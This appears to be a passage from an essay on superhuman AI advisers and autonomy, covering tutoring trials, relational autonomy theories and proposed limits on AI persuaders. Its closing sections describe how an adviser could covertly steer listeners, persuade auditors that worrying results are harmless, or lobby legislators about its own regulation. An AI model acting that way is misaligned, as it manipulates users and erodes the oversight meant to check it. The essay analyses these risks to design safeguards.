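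In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid out of wooden blocks, and compared this help to scaffolding. The tutor did what a child could not yet manage, such as keeping track of the goal, and left more to the child as the child improved. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish scaffolding from other help: it depends on what the learner has shown, decreases over time, and passes responsibility to the learner. The working rule is to give more help after a failure and less after a success.

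Hou and colleagues built an AI programming tutor that follows this rule. Suppose a learner has to decide whether a program should apply a surcharge before or after a discount. The tutor first names the decision and says where to find the answer. If the learner doesn't use that, the tutor gives a narrower hint, then a contrasting example, and finally the answer to that one question. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind of help.

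In the experiment, 131 adults used this scaffolding tutor for one task, an unrestricted assistant for another and a tutor that only asked questions for a third. The unrestricted assistant wrote the complete program in about three in five sessions. The question-only tutor gave the full answer in one in six sessions, after learners gave up, and the scaffolding tutor did so in one in sixteen. Participants reported more effort with the scaffolding tutor than with the unrestricted assistant, and less frustration than with the question-only tutor. The researchers did not test what participants could do alone afterwards.

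The tutor also had to judge when to reduce its help. Of the 515 occasions the researchers analysed, only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. On many others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program, or just said that everything was fine. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this difficulty the "fading" problem and notes that human teachers have it too.

A persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, whereas a teacher who uses scaffolding wants the pupil to manage without help. When the job-seeker gets her first offer, an AI adviser might list all the considerations. For her next offer, it could ask her to write the list and add only what she had missed. Anyone could then check whether this had worked by seeing how well she assesses an offer without the adviser.

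### What people can do after the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports this kind of check, a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops.

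The researchers randomly assigned the help each class had during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version supplied with the correct solutions, pupils' common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
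|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only about half the time, but the researchers concluded that pupils suffered mainly from using it as a crutch, not from its errors. Those pupils didn't think they had learned less. Pupils with the hint-giving version wrongly believed it had improved their exam results. A developer who relied on users' opinions would have missed both the harm from the ordinary chatbot and the lack of benefit from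 the hint-giving one.

Newer models can have the same effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it without warning. In the larger of two fraction experiments (585 people analysed), those who had lost the AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for those who never had it. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. These two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gap.

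The losses may be larger over longer periods. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent, while their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Most of the loss was among the roughly four in five AI users who finished their homework so quickly and so well that the AI had probably done it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The study was not a randomised trial, and pupils reported their own start dates, so other changes in their lives could account for some of the fall.

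Other trials show that AI can also teach. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students to spend an hour with a human tutor, with one of 13 AI tutors or watching unrelated videos. The 2,383 students in the analysis answered new mathematical or verbal questions modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students with AI tutors had gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos. Their gains were equivalent to those from human tutoring overall, although the result for the verbal questions alone was inconclusive. The AI tutors were therefore better than an hour without study, but they may not have been better than an hour alone with a textbook.

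Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Being allowed to use AI raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.28 standard deviations immediately and by 0.21 a week later, though the later estimate is less certain. The few students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage within the week. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to be steered towards using AI for help rather than answers. Later test scores rose in four of the six. Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing learners who chose for themselves how to use AI.

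Trials in schools have been encouraging but are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised science with an AI tutor averaged 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But 31 percent of pupils missed the final test, and more of those pupils were in the comparison group. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which human tutors supervised an AI called LearnLM. Pupils who used LearnLM succeeded on 66 percent of later, harder topics, compared with 61 percent for those who had only human tutors.

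Insight into individual learners can also help them learn. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports a five-month trial in ten Taipei high schools, in which an algorithm chose each student's next programming problem based on their earlier work. This raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence. The ability to predict a person makes a superhuman persuader dangerous, but it can also help make that person more capable.

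All these trials measured skill in a school subject or something close to it. None tested whether people became better at judging the AI's influence on their own opinions, and a tutor that teaches someone fractions very well could still steer their politics.

### How a superhuman teacher would differ from a human one

Pupils catch up with their teachers. Someone who studied a war at fifteen can read the documents at thirty and discover what the lessons left out. Former pupils also become parents and school inspectors, so teachers answer to people as capable as themselves. A superhuman adviser's listeners might never become as capable as the adviser. They could catch up on narrow matters, since anyone who has followed every step of a calculation understands it well enough. But learning about a subject doesn't remove the adviser's advantage in predicting how they will react. A patient who has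 mastered the facts about her illness still doesn't know how the adviser expects her to react to each wording. Auditors with equally capable AI systems could do some of the checking for her.

Teachers were also once pupils under much the same arrangement that they now run, and they remember being bored, frightened or misled in class. A language model learned from people, but it was never a child who had to trust adults about how to live. This difference is probably the hardest to remove. Developers could give long-standing users a say in how the adviser treats new ones, but they would also need to include people who had never used it, because the adviser might have shaped its users' opinions.

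A child has many teachers, and their biases partly cancel out. Suppose each of 25 teachers is biased by 10 points in one direction or the other, independently of the rest, and a pupil ends up with the average of their biases. That average will typically be about 10/√25, or 2 points. If one AI system with a 10-point bias replaces all 25 teachers, every pupil who uses it gets the full 10 points.

Using several AI systems would help, but less than one might expect from the number of products. The six models in the comparison with deliberative polls had very similar effects on opinion. Northcutt and colleagues found that AI tutors from the same company taught alike, as measured by how often they did things such as ask students to explain their thinking. Variety is still the easiest of these protections to restore, because a school can keep its human teachers and choose AI systems from rival developers.

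A teacher who shapes a six-year-old's values overrides few settled opinions, so teaching children is too permissive a precedent for advising adults, who have convictions of their own. An adviser that treated the job-seeker's wish to live near her sister as a gap in her education would be dismissing something she had decided for herself. Adult education is a better precedent. A woman who signs up for a statistics course has chosen the subject, can leave, and expects the teacher to help with her purposes. An AI adviser could likewise teach people what they ask to learn, though unequal power between adults can raise problems of its own.

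### When the precedent carries over

Teaching supports influence by a superhuman adviser when:

1. The person has asked to learn about the subject, and the adviser starts from the values she already has.
2. The adviser aims at her understanding and not her agreement, and tests without the adviser show that she is becoming more capable.
3. It encourages her to criticise its own choices, including what it leaves out.
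4. She keeps learning from people and systems that do not share its biases.
5. Independent auditors check whatever she cannot learn to check herself.

Researchers could test the third condition. After people had used an adviser for a few months, it would advise them on a new question but deliberately leave out several important facts. The researchers would compare how many of these people asked about the missing facts with how many did so among people who had never used the adviser. If regular users were less likely to ask, the adviser would be making them easier to steer, even if it had taught them a lot in other ways.

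Meeting these conditions also takes time. Someone who manages diabetes for thirty years makes similar decisions every day, so an adviser can gradually hand them over to her. A patient who must decide about an operation by Friday cannot learn enough to check what the adviser tells her, and she may never face the same choice again. The adviser is then more like a surgeon than a teacher, and she has to rely on the rules that govern what it may say.

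## Relational theories of autonomy and unequal power

A patient who relies on the rules that govern her adviser also depends on whoever can change them. Suppose her adviser gives every patient both figures and keeps its opinions to itself, but only because the company that owns it prefers this. The company could drop these rules tonight, and nobody could stop it. Even if the patient has no complaint about any conversation so far, some philosophers would still doubt that she is autonomous, because what she believes depends on the company's goodwill.

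### Relationships as a cause of autonomy and as part of it

Relational theories of autonomy grew out of a feminist dispute about whether autonomy was worth wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early critics associated autonomy with the "self-made man" who needs nobody, and were suspicious of it. Later writers kept the idea because it helped them explain how oppression harms people, but they wanted a version that suited people who depend on one another.

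One such version treats relationships as causes of autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships" with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. Relationships can also damage autonomy, as when constant ridicule makes someone stop trusting their own judgement. Few people would dispute this causal claim, but it still lets autonomy itself depend only on how a person thinks. A woman whose ability to reason survived a dreadful upbringing could be fully autonomous, however much power other people had over her.

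On the constitutive view, a relationship can be part of autonomy, just as it is part of being married. Two people with identical minds could then differ in autonomy because their relationships differ.

### Contented people under someone else's control

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms wishes of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is content with this, so she tends to qualify as autonomous under theories based on whether people approve of their own motives.

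Marina Oshana disagrees, and in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (Oshana, 1998) she argued against theories that look only at a person's psychology. Oshana (2006) later held that autonomy consists partly in a person's relations with others and partly in the absence of certain relations. In her view, the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Oshana imagines a woman living under the Taliban who sincerely accepts her subordinate role. She may not support herself or travel without a male relative, and she would be punished swiftly for any show of independence. Although she wills this way of life herself, it continues only because other people will it.

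The reverse case is a newly freed prisoner who longs to return to prison. He is autonomous, provided he can reason competently, because nobody now runs his life. In Oshana's theory, then, autonomy depends on who holds power over a person, not on what that person wants.

Husbands and religious police interfere a good deal, but Garnett's *The Autonomous Life* describes a slave whose master hardly interferes at all. The master inherited him, has no wish to own slaves, and mostly leaves him alone, although he feels under pressure not to free him. The slave still lacks autonomy, because the law would support the master if he changed his mind. For Garnett, people are autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to impose their wills on them. Someone who is easy to manipulate therefore lacks autonomy even if, by luck, nobody ever tries.

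Philip Pettit has a parallel theory of political freedom, which he calls non-domination. Sparrow (2023) quotes his definition in *Friendly AI will still be our master*: one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person interfering doesn't have to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. A kind master therefore still dominates his subjects, whom Pettit compares to a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases but could pull on the reins at any moment. A government also interferes with its citizens when it taxes them, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest its decisions.

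Republican writers such as Pettit have mostly focused on coercion, and Garnett extends the idea to psychological manipulation. But a friend who can convince you with good reasons is not your master. Garnett argues that this is because people are generally happy for others to persuade them with good reasons, so the persuader's will is not foreign to them. There are exceptions, such as a parent who does not want anyone to convince her that her missing child is probably dead. The power that threatens autonomy is therefore narrower than the power to change minds. For a superhuman adviser, it is mainly the power to steer people on questions where true statements could lead them to conflicting conclusions.

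### A friendly master

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligent AI hope to make it friendly, meaning that it cares about human interests. Sparrow replies that people living under a friendly AI would still be in the position of pets, though with a kind owner.

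Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if it asked them what they wanted and listened to their arguments. Citizens who remain unconvinced by a government can ultimately throw it out, but people could not throw out a superintelligence. Nor would it be enough for the AI never to want to harm anyone, since it would still be able to. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one. He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider researching AI at all.

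In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that the same reasoning counts against the existence of a perfectly good God, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. People who would still like there to be a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to destroy every civilisation that might threaten it. An AI able to stop this would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

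None of this shows that people would be free from domination under a friendly superintelligence. Luck claims that domination by the right kind of agent could be worth the loss of freedom, but he is not confident that an AI would be that kind of agent. His reply also suits emergencies better than ordinary advice, since it is hard to see what atrocity an adviser would prevent by keeping unchecked power over a woman's decision to move to another city.

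Sparrow has in mind a machine with power over everything. An adviser that can only talk has less power, because its listener can close the app. His argument applies more to a superhuman persuader the more people rely on it and the harder it is for them to stop.

### Why abstention would leave the power in place

If an unused power can take away autonomy, the argument for abstention runs into a new problem:

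1. Someone who is subject to an unchecked power to decide her beliefs lacks autonomy, whether or not anyone uses that power.
2. A persuader that chooses to abstain keeps the power, because it can start speaking again whenever it likes.
3. Its abstention therefore does not make her autonomous.
4. Only a limit that the persuader cannot remove could do that.

C, the measure of control introduced earlier, can distinguish restraint from a limit. Suppose an adviser could steer job-seekers with a C of 0.6 but says nothing. It exercises no control, but the control it could exercise remains 0.6 however long it stays silent. Now suppose a regulator restricts the adviser to sending everyone the same list of facts. The list may influence many people, but the adviser can no longer choose the direction of that influence, so both the control it exercises and the control it could exercise are zero.

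On this view, a persuader cannot give people autonomy by behaving well, however scrupulous it is. Once effective limits are in place, it may speak within them, because it is no longer exercising unchecked power.

The argument's first step is its weak point. When a silent adviser leaves a woman to think about a job, she decides by her own reasoning and values. The adviser's ability to intervene doesn't change how she reached her conclusion. Oshana and Garnett can accept this, because their theories concern a person's whole life, and a slave may make particular choices autonomously. The adviser's silence can therefore protect every decision she makes for ten years without making her position secure, because the adviser could still intervene in the next one.

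### People who seem autonomous anyway

Oshana's view denies autonomy to some people who seem highly autonomous. Diana Meyers points to rebels who flourish when they have social norms to oppose. Khader (2020) observes that some philosophers treat a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others, including Oshana, treat the same person as an example of its loss. Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, objects that the contented woman under the Taliban is largely imaginary. Herr cites research by Elaheh Rostami-Povey, who argues that the great majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's demands, openly or subtly. Those women had very little power over their circumstances, but calling them non-autonomous seems to overlook their resistance.

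Another complaint is that the view is disrespectful because it overrules a competent woman's opinion of her own life and might invite others to run it for her. Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning that it includes an ideal of how people should live. She adds that the commitment to autonomy can give way to other values. A woman may have good reasons for choosing a life with less autonomy, and Herr notes that Oshana allows the choice itself to be autonomous. In a set of commentaries by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), James Rocha suggests a further reply, that people earn respect through their capacity for autonomy. Someone who has the capacity but cannot exercise it would then keep her full claim to respect.

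These replies answer the charge of disrespect better than they account for the Afghan women who resisted. Catriona Mackenzie's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more useful for their case. She separates having the opportunities to direct one's life, having the skills to do so, and regarding oneself as having the authority to do so. The women lacked the opportunities, as Oshana argues, but they had the skills and the sense of authority, as her critics point out.

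### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund's theory is also constitutively relational, but it allows for great inequality. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), she holds that people are autonomous if they treat themselves as answerable to others for the commitments they act on. They don't have to win the argument or give reasons to every stranger who demands them, but they do need the humility to be open to finding that they cannot defend what they believe. On this view, a deeply deferential wife is not autonomous because she hears every criticism as meant for her husband, but a woman who accepts a subordinate role can be autonomous if she takes criticism of it seriously.

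Christman objects that if the purpose of answering is to examine one's reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions, and no particular relationship with other people would be necessary. Westlund replies that being able to answer is different from holding oneself to the expectation of answering. The deferential wife may be good at constructing arguments, but she does not think she owes anyone an answer. Natalie Stoljar worries that people who are never challenged, such as girls whose society denies them an education, may never develop the disposition to hold themselves answerable. Westlund insists that someone who is answerable but unchallenged still differs in an important way from someone who isn't answerable at all.

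Paul Benson adds that people must regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer for what they do. In his main example, a physician treats his excitable and imaginative wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment backs his opinion, so she comes to doubt herself. Her ability to reason is undamaged, but she no longer thinks of herself as someone whose reasons count. An adviser could do the same without saying anything false, by correcting a person's every small mistake until she stopped offering opinions.

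### A doctor, a charismatic friend and a superhuman adviser

A woman with diabetes may depend on one doctor for years without being able to check most of what he tells her. This need not put her under his control by Oshana's and Pettit's standards, because the law requires him to disclose material risks, she can see another doctor, and a regulator can end his career. If he were a prison doctor and the only one she could see, she would be much closer to being under his control, however good he was.

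Westlund would look at how the patient explains her treatment. A patient who says "My doctor told me to" is not necessarily showing deep deference if she can say why she trusts him. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, a later paper by Westlund, argues that people can share authority over their choices with others, but that this depends partly on others recognising them as equals in basic authority. The patient can let her doctor set her insulin dose and remain autonomous, provided that he would return the decision if she asked for it. For Benson, much depends on whether the doctor treats her in a way that lets her see herself as competent to ask.

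A charismatic friend has no official power, and nobody regulates friendship. On Pettit's view, the woman is usually safe because she can walk away and has other friends who reject his theories. She is less safe if he is also her landlord. Westlund's and Benson's theories can identify trouble even when leaving would be easy, for example if her sister criticises the friend's latest idea and the woman can say only that her sister would have to ask him. The woman may insist that she is thinking for herself while her sister is sure that she isn't. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, favours a dialogical approach when someone's view of their own autonomy conflicts with an outsider's. The sister would at least have to put her worry to the woman and listen to the reply.

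A superhuman adviser makes Westlund's and Benson's tests too easy to pass. Suppose the adviser picks five facts to get the job-seeker to accept, then prepares her for every question her family is likely to ask. She answers them fluently, remains open to objections and feels fully entitled to make the decision. The adviser can predict how both she and her critics will respond, so it can choose a conclusion that she will be able to defend. Stoljar argues in the chapter *Answerability* that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. The job-seeker is an example, because she can fairly take responsibility for a decision that the adviser arranged.

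Benson's condition also needs adjusting for an honest adviser that is nearly always right, because its listener would have good reason to lose confidence in her own opinions. Carolyn McLeod, who writes about self-trust in medicine, holds that self-trust must be justified, so a person who overrates her competence does not become more autonomous by trusting herself. The job-seeker can reasonably trust the adviser over herself about rents and commuting times, but she needs to keep believing that she is the one who has to answer for where she lives.

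Oshana's and Pettit's theories account for the danger that Westlund's and Benson's do not, but they are also incomplete. Even an adviser under excellent supervision could steer a patient once before anyone noticed. Limits on a persuader's power make such conduct risky and correctable, but a rule against steering is still needed.

### Checks that a listener cannot judge

A limit protects people only if they, or others acting for them, control it. Luck quotes Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who hold that power is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably constrain it and give the people subject to it control over its use. A company's published promise to train its adviser not to steer people doesn't meet this standard if the company can retrain the adviser next week. The promise comes much closer to meeting it when it is a condition of a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

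Rival advisers are the most familiar check. A listener who can't tell which of two advisers is right can still notice that they disagree and slow down. Suppose one adviser leaves out an important fact, and each of three rivals has an independent 70 percent chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. If the rivals share the same blind spots, so that they all mention it or all miss it, the chance stays at 70 percent however many she consults. A system that defended her interests and was as capable as the persuader could help, but she would have to trust its aims too.

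The right to leave is easy to grant but can offer little protection. Garnett counts people as subject to another's will when the consequences of refusing would be so bad that no one could reasonably expect them to refuse. Someone whose adviser holds her medical history, runs her finances and writes her job applications may be in that position, even if she has a cancel button. Laws could require companies to let users take their records to a rival, but a persuader could still talk them into staying. Scheduled breaks would protect users more reliably, because users would not have to decide to leave. For example, every user might spend one month a year with a different company's adviser, unless they had opted out before they began using the first.

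Independent auditors can check a persuader on behalf of listeners who can't check it themselves. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, but they are not at the airline's mercy, because inspectors can ground the plane. Sparrow stresses that power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must stop if they fail to justify themselves. An auditor who can suspend a persuader can enforce this, but one who can only publish a critical report cannot. Listeners need to know that the auditor exists and how to complain, but they don't need to understand the tests.

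She also shouldn't rely on how the relationship feels. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence because they could never be its equals. But the test works only if people have an accurate sense of their relationships, and a superhuman persuader could make its listeners feel entirely at ease. They might then pass the test without being free.

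The hardest problem is that if auditors discuss their findings with the adviser, it may persuade them that a worrying result is harmless. They could reduce this risk by fixing the consequences before a trial. For instance, they might announce that they will suspend any adviser that achieves a C above 0.1 when instructed to steer people. Staff who never converse with the adviser would run the trial and apply the rule. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the adviser could not persuade the staff to waive it afterwards.

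The adviser might instead persuade the voters and legislators who decide whether the auditors keep their powers. There is a good case for a law, enforced by the auditors, that bars it from discussing its own regulation with users. It would refer those questions to people and systems with no stake in the answer, much as a judge steps aside from a case in which she is a party, but it could discuss almost anything else.
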